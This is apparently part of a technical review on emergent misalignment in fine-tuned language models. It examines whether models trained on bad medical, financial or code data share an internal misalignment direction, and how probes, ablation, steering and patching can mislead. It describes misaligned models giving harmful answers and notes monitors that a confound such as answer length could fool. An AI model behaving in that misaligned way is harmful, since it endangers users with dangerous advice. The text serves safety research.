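The experiment used a single base model, so the size of the effect may not generalize. But paired safe and harmful answers like these are an obvious choice for training a probe, and a probe trained on pairs that weren't matched for length could have learned to detect length. The team could then have seen the probe's signal fall as training on safe answers made the model's answers longer, and mistaken the drop for an internal sign of recovery.

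### Control tasks, matching and identical text

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for language-model probes in 2019. They were concerned that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the model had encoded. In a task such as labeling parts of speech, the control gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing. The difference between the real and control accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

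selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The meaningless image groups in the EEG study worked similarly. For misalignment, a researcher could randomly label four of the eight standard questions "good" and four "bad", then train a probe on half the answers to each. The probe would probably classify the other half almost perfectly, because the question is easy to recognize from the answer. A misalignment probe with 95% accuracy on the same split would then look much less impressive. Shuffling the label of every answer separately would miss this problem, because recognizing the question would no longer help the probe predict the label.

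However, a control task does not rule out a confound. A probe that relies on length would do well on the real task and badly on random labels, so it would have high selectivity.

To control for confounds, a researcher can test the probe on a subset of aligned and misaligned answers with similar length, format, topic and tone. Given the bias that Snoek and colleagues found, writing or generating matched answers in advance is better than discarding unmatched ones. A stricter test reverses the confound. If misaligned answers in the test set average 120 tokens and aligned ones average 80, the accuracy of the probe that relies on length falls from 84% to 16%, while that of a probe that detects misalignment doesn't change.

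The tightest control keeps the text identical and changes only its context. In the brain study *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition*, people judged the same personality descriptions in relation to different people, so the descriptions could not explain what the decoder picked up. The cue words still differed, and "Mother" is shorter than "Present Self", so the researchers compared cues with equal numbers of words. They also found that a decoder trained to distinguish "Mother" from "Queen" could distinguish "Present Self" from "Past Self", and that one trained on the second pair could distinguish the first.

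The safety team could do something similar with the harmful answer about the seizure. In one prompt, a parent asks for advice and the assistant gives that answer. In the other, a medical teacher asks for an example of dangerous advice to warn students about, and the assistant gives the same answer word for word. If the probe gives the answer the same score in both contexts, it is probably responding to the text of the answer. If it scores the answer to the parent higher, the difference must come from the context, although the probe might still be responding to a word like "students". Using several wordings of each context, and leaving some out of training, would help rule that out.

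The team can also give the base model and both fine-tunes identical text, as when measuring shifts. But a model may be in a different state when it reads someone else's harmful answer than when it writes one, so the team would also need to test the probe on each model's own answers, matched for length and the other surface features.

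## Do different fine-tunes share a misalignment direction?

The safety team could also compute the misalignment direction in each of its two models and take the cosine between the two directions, which doesn't require training a probe. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda did this for models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. They found high cosines and concluded that such models converge on one direction. If that holds generally, one monitor and one repair might work for many fine-tuning routes. Later studies found similar agreement for some pairs of models and none for others.

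### The convergence claim

Li and colleagues report that the directions in the 2025 study, which used models from the Qwen2.5 family, had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) adds that ablating a direction from one of these models reduced misbehavior in others trained with different settings.

The same four researchers repeated the claim in 2026 in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They also trained models to learn the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned, by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. This narrow solution has its own linear representation, so the convergence claim is about broadly misaligned models. The broad solution fits the training data better and is more robust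 to perturbations, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce it.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and computed a misalignment direction for each model. The directions of the medical, financial and extreme-sports models had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 with each other. The directions of the models trained on bad legal and bad security advice had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical model's direction. A probe trained on any of the six models detected harmful answers in the other five better than chance.

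The models had similar directions for harmful answers but described themselves in opposite ways. When Weckauff and colleagues asked each model which of two AI systems it resembled, the medical, financial and sports models picked the misaligned one in at least 96% of runs. The legal and security models always picked the aligned one, although they gave harmful answers about as often as the other three.

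*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared shifts instead of misalignment directions. For three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again on medical, financial and sports advice, its index of agreement averaged 0.90 and was at least 0.84 at every layer measured.

### What a cosine of 0.8 can hide

Suppose two models have the misalignment directions

a = (2, 1, 0) and b = (2, 0, 1)

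They have a common part of length 2, and each has a part of length 1 that is orthogonal to the other's. The dot product is 4 and both vectors have length √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. More generally, if the common part has length c and the separate parts have length p,

cosine = c² / (c² + p²)

The common part might be misalignment, with the separate parts reflecting the topics of the training data. Or the common part could equally be a style, such as a confident tone without caveats, with everything harmful in the separate parts. The cosine would be 0.8 in either case. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure the suspected style direction separately, remove it from both vectors and recompute the cosine.

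Topic can dominate a difference of averages in the same way. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested a concept for which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A steering vector built from averages then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. Removing the topic component restored the score. If two models' directions each had that cosine with the same topic direction and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other would be 0.849², or about 0.72.

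Weckauff and colleagues gave all six models the same 350 questions, so the directions may be similar partly because the same questions drew harmful answers from every model. Evaluation questions can cause the same problem for probes. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same question would avoid this.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured the effect of shared material on emotion directions in a speech model. When the directions for two emotions came from recordings of the same ten speakers, roughly a third of their apparent similarity was due to the speakers' identities. Two directions for anger, each built from a different group of speakers, had a cosine of only 0.65, which sets a ceiling for comparisons between the groups. The cosine between anger and surprise across the groups was 0.60, close to that ceiling.

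Haseeb and Tahir had every fine-tune read the same 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, all written by their medical model. This removes differences in what the models say, but it also makes the directions more alike for a reason unrelated to fine-tuning. Any model that represents the difference between the aligned and misaligned answers will give a similar direction, probably including the base model. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their directions may encode content or style, and they used them only to trace which attention heads contribute.

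### The right floor for a cosine

Comparing a cosine of 0.8 with the chance level of about 0.014 in 5,120 dimensions is a very weak test, because directions from a language model are not random and even unrelated ones tend to overlap. *From Stories to Features* (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 concepts and found that the direction from coldness to warmth had a median cosine of 0.163 with the others.

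*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used a better baseline, random adapters matched to the real ones. Their agreement was 0.11, far below the 0.90 for the real adapters. A fine-tune on good advice would be a stricter baseline, because a random adapter has not learned to write advice.

Results in the same paper make style an obvious candidate for what two directions have in common. The unmodified model processed identical answers after different instructions about who was speaking, and the paper compared the resulting subspaces (sets of a few directions) across four domains. Subspaces for style, such as formal or casual, overlapped by 0.80 between domains, while those for a reckless or cautious speaker overlapped by 0.51. Style was not the whole explanation in that model, because the part of the reckless-speaker subspaces shared across domains overlapped by only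 0.18 with the corresponding part of the style subspaces.

A harmless fine-tune can't provide a floor for misalignment directions in the usual way, because it produces too few misaligned answers to average. The researcher can instead run a misaligned model's answers through the base model or the harmless fine-tune and compute the direction from those activations. If that direction also has a cosine of 0.8 with the misaligned models' directions, the agreement reflects how the base model represents harmful text, and fine-tuning need not have created it.

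### Bad advice and insecure code

Li and colleagues looked for models outside the group that the convergence claim was based on. They applied the 2025 method to Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One of their datasets contains unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these preferences can also make a model misaligned. They rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as programming tasks with the same content. For example, a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a request for a function that decides whether a person may donate.

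| Base model | Training data of the two models | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
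| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The first row reproduces the convergence result in a different model family. Training also updated all the weights in the medical models, so the agreement does not seem to depend on low-rank adapters. The fifth row is the most informative because the medical content is the same in both datasets. Presenting that content as code was enough to lower the cosine to 0.46, well below the 0.80 between medical advice and odd tastes in music.

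Part of the drop could be measurement error. Putting the data in code form cut misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets tested, and a model with fewer misaligned answers gives a noisier average. Let r₁ and r₂ be the cosines that each model's direction would have with a second estimate of itself, made from new answers. Then, approximately,

observed cosine = true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

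If the reliabilities r₁ and r₂ were 0.9 and 0.4, a true cosine of 0.8 would appear as 0.48. *From Stories to Features* estimates this kind of reliability by splitting the examples for each concept in half and comparing the two directions. The same test here would show how much of the fall to 0.46 is real. But noise pulls cosines toward zero, so it doesn't explain why the cosine with the recast aesthetic data was negative at every layer.

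The insecure-code models tend to answer ordinary questions with code, which may also affect the comparison. If the judge doesn't count these replies as misaligned, the aligned group will contain more code than the misaligned group, and the direction will partly point from code to prose. A medical model writes prose in both groups, so its direction would have no such component. The researcher could rule this out by computing both directions from prose answers only.

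### When removing another model's direction backfires

Li and colleagues also tested whether ablating one model's misalignment direction could reduce misalignment in another. Ablating the medical Olmo model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.28%, more than triple the original.

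The low cosine does not explain this increase. If two directions have a cosine of −0.04, removing one takes away only 0.04², or 0.16%, of the other's squared length. The medical direction would be almost unchanged, so the misalignment rate should stay near 4.48%.

One possible explanation is that ablation sets a component to zero, which may be an unusual value for it. For example, the medical model's activations might average −5 along the insecure-code direction, because that direction points toward the code model's misaligned answers. Setting the component to 0 would then have the same average effect as adding 5, which steers the model toward misalignment. If so, the direction can influence misbehavior in both models, even though only the insecure-code training used it.

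Another explanation is that removing almost any direction with a large average component disturbs this model. Li and colleagues list no random direction among their conditions, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It does show that removing the insecure-code direction is an unsafe way to repair this medical model, but it is weaker evidence that the two models' misbehavior has nothing in common internally.

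### Misbehavior confined to one domain

Bakman and colleagues found even less agreement when they studied training data that is aligned in one context but causes misaligned answers in another. Training on animal breeding led to misaligned answers about gender equality, training on data sharing to misaligned answers about privacy, and training on risky physical acts to misaligned answers about people's physical safety. The models' misalignment directions, computed by the 2025 method, were nearly orthogonal across the three domains. The researchers conclude that no single "evilness" vector underlies these behaviors.

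This does not directly refute the convergence claim, because these models misbehave mainly in the domain that matches their training and rarely on the eight standard questions. For instance, training on data sharing raised misaligned answers about privacy from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, depending on the base model. Some misbehavior did spill over between domains. Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned privacy answers 13% of the time after training on risky physical acts, compared with 31% after training on data sharing.

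The narrow solution in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also has its own representation, so separate directions for narrowly misaligned models are not surprising. The privacy direction may mostly represent recommending that someone keep or share data, and the gender direction may represent choosing by sex. A judge calls both behaviors misaligned, but the models don't have to represent what the behaviors have in common.

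The study rules out the broader claim that all fine-tuning that produces misaligned answers does so through the same direction. A monitor built from emergent misalignment could easily miss a model that gives bad advice only about privacy.

### Three clusters in Llama models

A draft that Hunter posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 is harder to reconcile with the convergence claim, because it includes three models trained on the usual advice datasets. Hunter compared steering vectors from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One research group trained the medical, financial and sports models, and Andy Arditi independently trained a second medical model. Hunter trained the other two, one on helpful answers full of profanity and one on malicious answers.

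The vectors formed three clusters:

- the two medical models, with a cosine of 0.853
- the financial and sports models, with a cosine of 0.746
- the profanity and malicious models, with a cosine of 0.412

Cosines between vectors from different clusters were near zero or negative. For example, the medical and profanity vectors had a cosine of −0.235. The clusters are not explained by which laboratory the models came from, since medical models from different laboratories had closely aligned vectors, while the medical and financial models from one laboratory did not.

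The draft makes two incompatible claims about these results. Its introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60–80% of the similarity structure, while its later sections argue that there is no shared core. The cosines support the later sections. If a common direction accounted for a share s of each vector's squared length, the cosine between two vectors would be

s + (1 − s)ρ

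where ρ is the cosine between the parts left over. Since ρ can't be below −1, a share of 60% would make every cosine at least 0.2. The value of −0.235 is therefore impossible if the draft means a shared component in this sense.

Despite the low cosines, Hunter's vectors were 57–64% effective at steering the other group's models, while that group's vectors were only 12–15% effective on Hunter's. Hunter suggests that training on profanity or malice produces a more general form of misalignment, but the asymmetry can also come from differences in noise or in how strongly each model misbehaves. The 57–64% result is also surprising if, as Hunter argues, the clusters are independent mechanisms. Nearly orthogonal vectors can still affect the same behavior, for example if later layers respond to both, or if a judge gives worse alignment scores to any answer that becomes abusive.

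### Which difference between the studies matters most

The studies differ in data format, in how broadly their models misbehave, in the base model and in how the researchers extracted the directions.

| Study | Base model | Models compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Advice with advice | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B | Advice with advice | 0.77 |
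| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B | Advice with insecure code | −0.04 and 0.18 |
| Bakman and colleagues | Four Llama and Qwen3 models | Three narrow kinds of misbehavior | Near 0 |
| Hunter | Llama-3.1-8B | Medical with financial or sports advice | Near 0 or negative |

**Data format** is the best-supported explanation, because Li and colleagues changed it while keeping the base model and the content the same. The security-advice model of Weckauff and colleagues also fits. Its topic is close to insecure code, but its data is advice, and its direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the medical direction.

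Behavior follows a similar pattern. Askin and colleagues trained models on every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. It also transferred well between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can tell the user directly what to do. This suggests that "format" in Li and colleagues' study may partly mean the task, since turning a medical question into a programming exercise changes what the model is asked to do as well as how its answer looks.

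Bakman and colleagues' training sets all consist of questions and answers, so format alone would not predict their results. Breadth of misbehavior accounts for them better, but none of these comparisons varies breadth while keeping the data the same. With the training penalty from *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, one could train a broad and a narrow model on each of two advice datasets, then check whether the misalignment directions of the two broad models are more similar than those of the two narrow models.

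Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and abusive language. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior could differ widely in which kinds they showed. This matters when comparing misalignment directions by cosine similarity, because each direction averages over whatever misaligned answers the model gives.

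Suppose two models share the same directions for deception and abuse, and these directions are orthogonal and equal in length. If 90% of the first model's misaligned answers are deceptive and 10% are abusive, its average direction is (0.9, 0.1). If the second model has the opposite mix, its average direction is (0.1, 0.9), and the cosine between the two is 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. The models represent each behavior identically, but comparing their average directions makes them look almost unrelated. Computing a separate direction for each behavior would avoid this error. The test items from Domingues and colleagues, about 400 per behavior, would be a good starting point.

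The evidence on the base model is mixed. The directions found in advice models agree within both Qwen2.5 and Olmo, so convergence isn't limited to one family. This doesn't show whether the two families share a direction with each other, because their activations have no common coordinates. Syed trained small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code and measured the average shift in each model's activations. Subtracting a model's own shift reduced the number of ordinary questions it answered with code or references to insecure programming, from 83 to 32 out of 115 in Llama. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models.

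Syed then used linear regression to translate shifts from one family to another. Six of the 12 translations reduced the unwanted code, but random or orthogonal directions worked about as well, so the reductions are not evidence of a shared direction. The results are not strong evidence against one either, because each translation was fitted on 115 prompts, far fewer than the number of values in an activation, and could easily have been inaccurate. The test also mostly measured format, since an answer could count as misaligned just for containing harmless code.

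**Extraction method** may explain why the vectors from Hunter's medical and financial models don't align when those from similar models elsewhere do. Hunter took each vector from the layer where it steered best, and this layer varied slightly between models. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more extreme effect of layer choice, in vectors that make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. Several of these vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, but one taken from layer 3 aligned with none of them. That vector still worked on a different set of questions, so a very low cosine did not rule out a similar effect on behavior.

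A slight difference in layer seems unlikely to make a cosine of 0.8 negative, so the base model could still be part of the explanation. Recomputing Hunter's six directions at every layer, using the same layer for all models in each comparison, would show whether the choice of layer is responsible. If the directions from the medical and financial models still differed, the next step would be to train Llama and Qwen models on identical data and extract their directions the same way.

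## Causal tests of sameness

A high cosine similarity between two models' misalignment directions doesn't show that either model uses its direction. To test whether they do, researchers remove model A's direction from model B's activations while B answers questions. If B then misbehaves less, and removing a random direction makes no difference, they conclude that B uses the same direction as A. The 2025 study behind the convergence claim relied partly on such a test.

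### What a transferred removal adds to a cosine

If A's and B's directions have a high cosine similarity and B's own direction matters in B, removing A's direction from B is almost guaranteed to reduce B's misbehavior somewhat. Suppose fine-tuning moved B's activations along B's direction, which has a cosine of 0.8 with A's. Removing A's direction then cancels 0.8², or 64%, of the movement along B's direction.

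The test is more useful for finding which part of two similar directions matters. In the earlier example, a = (2, 1, 0) and b = (2, 0, 1) have a common part in the first number and separate parts in the other two. If fine-tuning moved B's activations by (2, 0, 1), removing direction a would leave (0.4, −0.8, 1). That would remove 80% of the common part and none of B's separate part. If the common part produced only a confident tone and the third number produced the harm, B would still give harmful answers. A large drop in misbehavior is therefore evidence that the common part matters.

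The effect of removing B's own direction is the ceiling for the test, and it can be low. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), removing a model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small subspace from a finished model eliminated 36% of its misalignment, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%. Either the remaining misalignment reached the answers by other routes or the removal was too weak, and the experiment can't distinguish these. Two models could therefore share the part that removal affects and differ in everything else.

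### Other reasons a removal can work

Different mechanisms can feed into the same later step. Suppose fine-tuning raises a number p at layer 10 in model A and a number q at layer 10 in model B. Layer 20 computes m = p + q, and a high m produces a harmful answer. Removing p repairs only model A, but removing m repairs both models, even though fine-tuning changed a different number in each.

Some convergence of this kind is likely in late layers, because every harmful answer has to be expressed in harmful words. Repeating the removal at each layer would show how early the transfer begins to work. A shared late step might be good enough for the safety team, since a monitor on m would detect misbehavior in both models, but it would not show that the two kinds of training had made the same change.

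Removing a direction might also reduce misaligned answers by damaging the model's overall behavior as an assistant. The subspace in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction that represents the assistant role. When the experiment removed the subspace throughout training, taking out this overlap first did not change the result. General damage to the assistant role is therefore a less likely explanation in that experiment, but it could still explain the effect of removing a direction from a finished model.

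Using random subspaces as controls can make the effect of removing a particular subspace look more specific than it is. On average, a random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space contains 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length. If the subspace of interest contains 5%, removing it takes out 64 times as much. Removing the random subspace would then have little effect, regardless of what the subspace of interest represents. The random subspaces in the same paper had the same number of dimensions as the real one and were removed at the same layers, but they were not matched for how much of the activation they contained. A better control would remove an equally large component with an unrelated meaning, such as formality.

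### Steering shows what a direction can cause

Adding A's direction to B tests whether the direction can cause misbehavior in B, but not whether B's training used it. Bakman and colleagues got misaligned answers by steering base models that had not been through the harmful fine-tuning. Adding to one quantity can also imitate a change that training made to another, as in the example of the two models that stopped refusing.

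Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, a small but clear increase over the rate of about 1.1% for random directions. The same method can test a direction from a model that represents misalignment but doesn't give misaligned answers.

They also found that pushing a model along the same direction during training did not make it broadly misaligned afterward. Steering can therefore show that a direction produces a behavior while the model runs, but not that the direction is enough to teach the behavior.

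### Patching can open an unused pathway

Patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher changes only the component of the activation along v:

h ← h + (p′ − p)v

Here p is the component in the current run and p′ the component in the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can change as expected even when the model does not store the relevant information along v.

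Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first number carries information that nothing later uses. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third normally determines the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two numbers. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output that an input of 5 gives, even though the third number hasn't changed. The patch produces it by using the difference between the inputs in the unused first number to change the dormant second one.

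Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model should predict "Mary". They trained a direction to represent the order of the two names, then patched along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's advantage over the wrong one. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely.

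| Patch at layer 8 | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Trained direction inside the MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| All activations inside the MLP | −8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% |

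Most of the effect inside the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP had a slight opposite effect. The researchers also found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it doubtful that such directions reflect something the MLP learned. They recommend patching in the residual stream, because every update at a token must pass through it.

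In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and consider these effects ordinary facts about information spread across many neurons. They interpret the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so one that accounts for half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the prediction.

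Wu and colleagues also applied the test for illusions to the copying network's third hidden number, which does carry the input. Deleting the part of its direction that can't affect the output reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify this direction as illusory. But the output drops only if the remaining part is left at its reduced length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 again, and so does the patch along the supposedly illusory direction. Because the network has only one output, only one direction can affect it, so we can't tell from this example whether the test works in larger models.

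Although the two groups disagree on other points, Wu and colleagues also found the name order in the residual stream at layer 8, where a patch succeeded 70% of the time, and found little of it in the MLP.

A similar problem could arise when researchers transfer a direction between fine-tunes, even in the residual stream. A direction computed from model A includes whatever varies with misalignment in A, and some of that may be dormant in model B. Adding the direction to B could activate a pathway that B's own misbehavior doesn't use. Removing a direction can also set a component to an unusual value, which may be why removing the insecure-code direction made a medical model worse.

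### Exchanging activations between models

A stronger test puts A's internal state into B and measures how much of B's own effect returns. Both models process the same text. The researcher picks a component, such as an attention head, and measures B's preference for harmful answers three times: with the component's own output (S_own), with the base model's output in its place (S_base), and with A's output in its place (S_donor). Then

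recovery = (S_donor − S_base) / (S_own − S_base)

Recovery is 0 if A's output has no more effect than the base model's, and 1 if it has as much effect as B's own. For example, if B's output scores 0.5, the base model's scores 0.1 and A's scores 0.4, recovery is 0.75.

Removing the component only shows that B depends on it. Recovery also requires A's version of it to have a similar effect on B's later layers. In the example with p and q, A's fine-tuning never changed q, so putting A's value of q into B gives a recovery of 0. Exchanging the component's entire output also avoids splitting it along an arbitrary direction. The patches in GPT-2 made such a split, and so combined an unused part with a dormant one.

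The choice of component still matters. Exchanging m at layer 20 would give high recovery even though the causes at layer 10 differ. At the extreme, copying the whole residual stream after the last layer makes B produce A's prediction, so any two misaligned models would pass. The test is informative only for components small or early enough that B still does much of the computation itself.

### Three attention heads in three models

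Haseeb and Tahir ran this test on their three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They had ranked 368 attention heads in each model, and three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five in all three models. Each pair of models shared seven of its top ten heads, and the rank correlations over all 368 heads were between 0.46 and 0.60.

The top five heads account for only part of the internal change. Copying all five into the base model produced about 22% of the medical model's movement toward its misalignment direction at the chosen layer, 48% of the financial model's and 52% of the sports model's.

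To test the effect on behavior, the researchers replaced the output of each model's own top five heads with the base model's while the model wrote its answers. They compared the results with those from doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Model | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five | After replacing random heads (average) | Top five compared with random, in points (95% interval) |
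|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |

In each model, the top five heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets did, and the number of coherent answers rose slightly. In the financial and sports models, five heads account for most of the misaligned answers to these questions. The medical result is much weaker, and its interval comes close to zero.

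The exchange used only the three heads that appeared in every list. The preference measure compares the average log-probability per token of a prepared misaligned answer with that of an aligned one. The table gives the average recovery, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Source of the heads | Into the medical model | Into the financial model | Into the sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | | 0.59 (0.42 to 0.81) | 0.83 (0.57 to 1.08) |
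| Financial | 1.10 (0.74 to 1.47) | | 1.04 (0.76 to 1.34) |
| Sports | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.67) | 0.98 (0.79 to 1.18) | |

On every prompt that could be scored, heads swapped in from another model moved the preference in the same direction as the model's own heads. This successful substitution is better evidence of a shared causal role than matching positions in a ranking.

The values above 1 probably mean little, because they are averages of ratios for single prompts, and a ratio can become very large when the model's own effect is small. One prompt gave 2.73 and another 0.02. Dividing one average effect by the other instead gives a range of 0.58 to 1.09, and the highest value in the table, 1.19, falls to about 0.96.

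The medical heads seem to be weaker replacements. Their effect in their own model was 0.057, compared with 0.120 for the financial heads in theirs. But the receiving model's later layers must also limit the effect, because the financial heads had about the same effect in the medical model as that model's own heads. If the effect depended only on the source, it would have been about twice as large.

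### How much the exchange supports

A recovery of 1 applies only to the effect of three heads, which is part of a model's misalignment. The three heads contributed 0.057 to 0.120 to the preference for misaligned answers. Fine-tuning had raised that preference by about 0.29 on another ten prompts, so the heads account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the total. The researchers didn't let the models write answers with exchanged heads, so they haven't yet shown that the exchange changes what the models say as well as what they prefer.

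The replacement and exchange experiments used the same nine test prompts. The replacement experiment collected 144 answers per condition, 16 for each prompt, but answers to the same prompt are not independent tests. The medical model wrote all the prepared answers, including those used to derive the directions for selecting the heads, so the results could partly reflect its writing style.

The training runs were similar too. All three used the same base model, adapter settings and random seed (0), which may have given the adapters the same starting values. All three datasets consist of bad advice, the kind of data for which misalignment directions agree best. An exchange between an advice model and an insecure-code model would be much more informative.

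A fourth model, trained on good medical advice, provides some evidence that the heads are specific to misalignment. Resetting the five heads identified in the misaligned medical model changed the fourth model's preference only from −0.151 to −0.147. But the researchers didn't rank the fourth model's own heads or put them into the misaligned models. If heads from harmless training also produced a high recovery, the exchange would show only that fine-tunes of this base model are compatible.

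### Sameness in the weights

Two models can also be the same in the weights that fine-tuning changed. Puri and Prakash describe a 2025 study by Arturi and colleagues, who found that adapters trained on different harmful tasks share a low-dimensional subspace, with principal angles near 20° (a cosine of about 0.94). The first principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each later angle is measured the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, even the smallest angle would be about 81°.

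The overlap is therefore far from chance, but adapters trained on good advice would again be a stricter baseline.

Arturi and colleagues also found that interpolating between the weights of two misaligned fine-tunes produced models that were still misaligned. This shows that the updates are compatible, but not that they are the same, because the midpoint contains half of each update and half of one might be enough to cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, however, reports that adding together four adapters from different domains, without further training, raised the probability of misaligned answers, but three of the four raised it more on their own. That measure isn't specific to misalignment, since training on harmless data from four domains raised it by almost the same amount as the combined adapters.

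Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied the weights that a behavior needs instead of the weights that training changes. For each weight w they computed

importance = w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the answer is improbable. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w. A strongly negative importance therefore means that deleting the weight would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative values, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

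Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 70,000 to 140,000 in a model with 14 billion, sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the researchers had written a compliant opening for the model to continue. Deleting weights chosen using answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Deleting random weights of similar size didn't have this effect.

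In a separate experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the answers of models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice to choose which weights to delete from the original model. They then fine-tuned the model with those weights removed. It still learned to give bad advice in the training domain but gave fewer misaligned answers in other domains. In most cases, deleting weights chosen using one domain also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

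Deleting the weights behind harmful compliance did not reduce emergent misalignment. Complying with harmful requests and giving harmful answers to innocent questions therefore seem to depend on different weights, although different topics within each behavior can share weights. This is a reason to expect fine-tuning routes that remove refusals to differ internally from routes that cause emergent misalignment.

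The deletions show that broad misalignment needs certain weights to develop. Training might change those weights in every domain, or it might leave them alone and change others that work through them, so different domains could need the same weights but have different updates.

### Why weights and activations can disagree

In a rank-1 adapter, let a be the single row of A and b the single column of B, so that

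change in output = (a · x)b

Suppose two fine-tunes have the same b, but one has a = (1, 0) and the other has a = (0, 1). For the input x = (1, 1), both updates add exactly b to the activations, yet the cosine between the two weight updates is 0 because they respond to different parts of the input. For x = (1, 0), only the first update has any effect. Two models could therefore match on one set of prompts and differ on another.

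Identical updates can also have different effects if earlier layers supply different inputs. The output of an attention head in the exchange may have changed because training altered the head's own weights or because it altered earlier components that supply its input. Haseeb and Tahir note that their method doesn't isolate the responsible weights.

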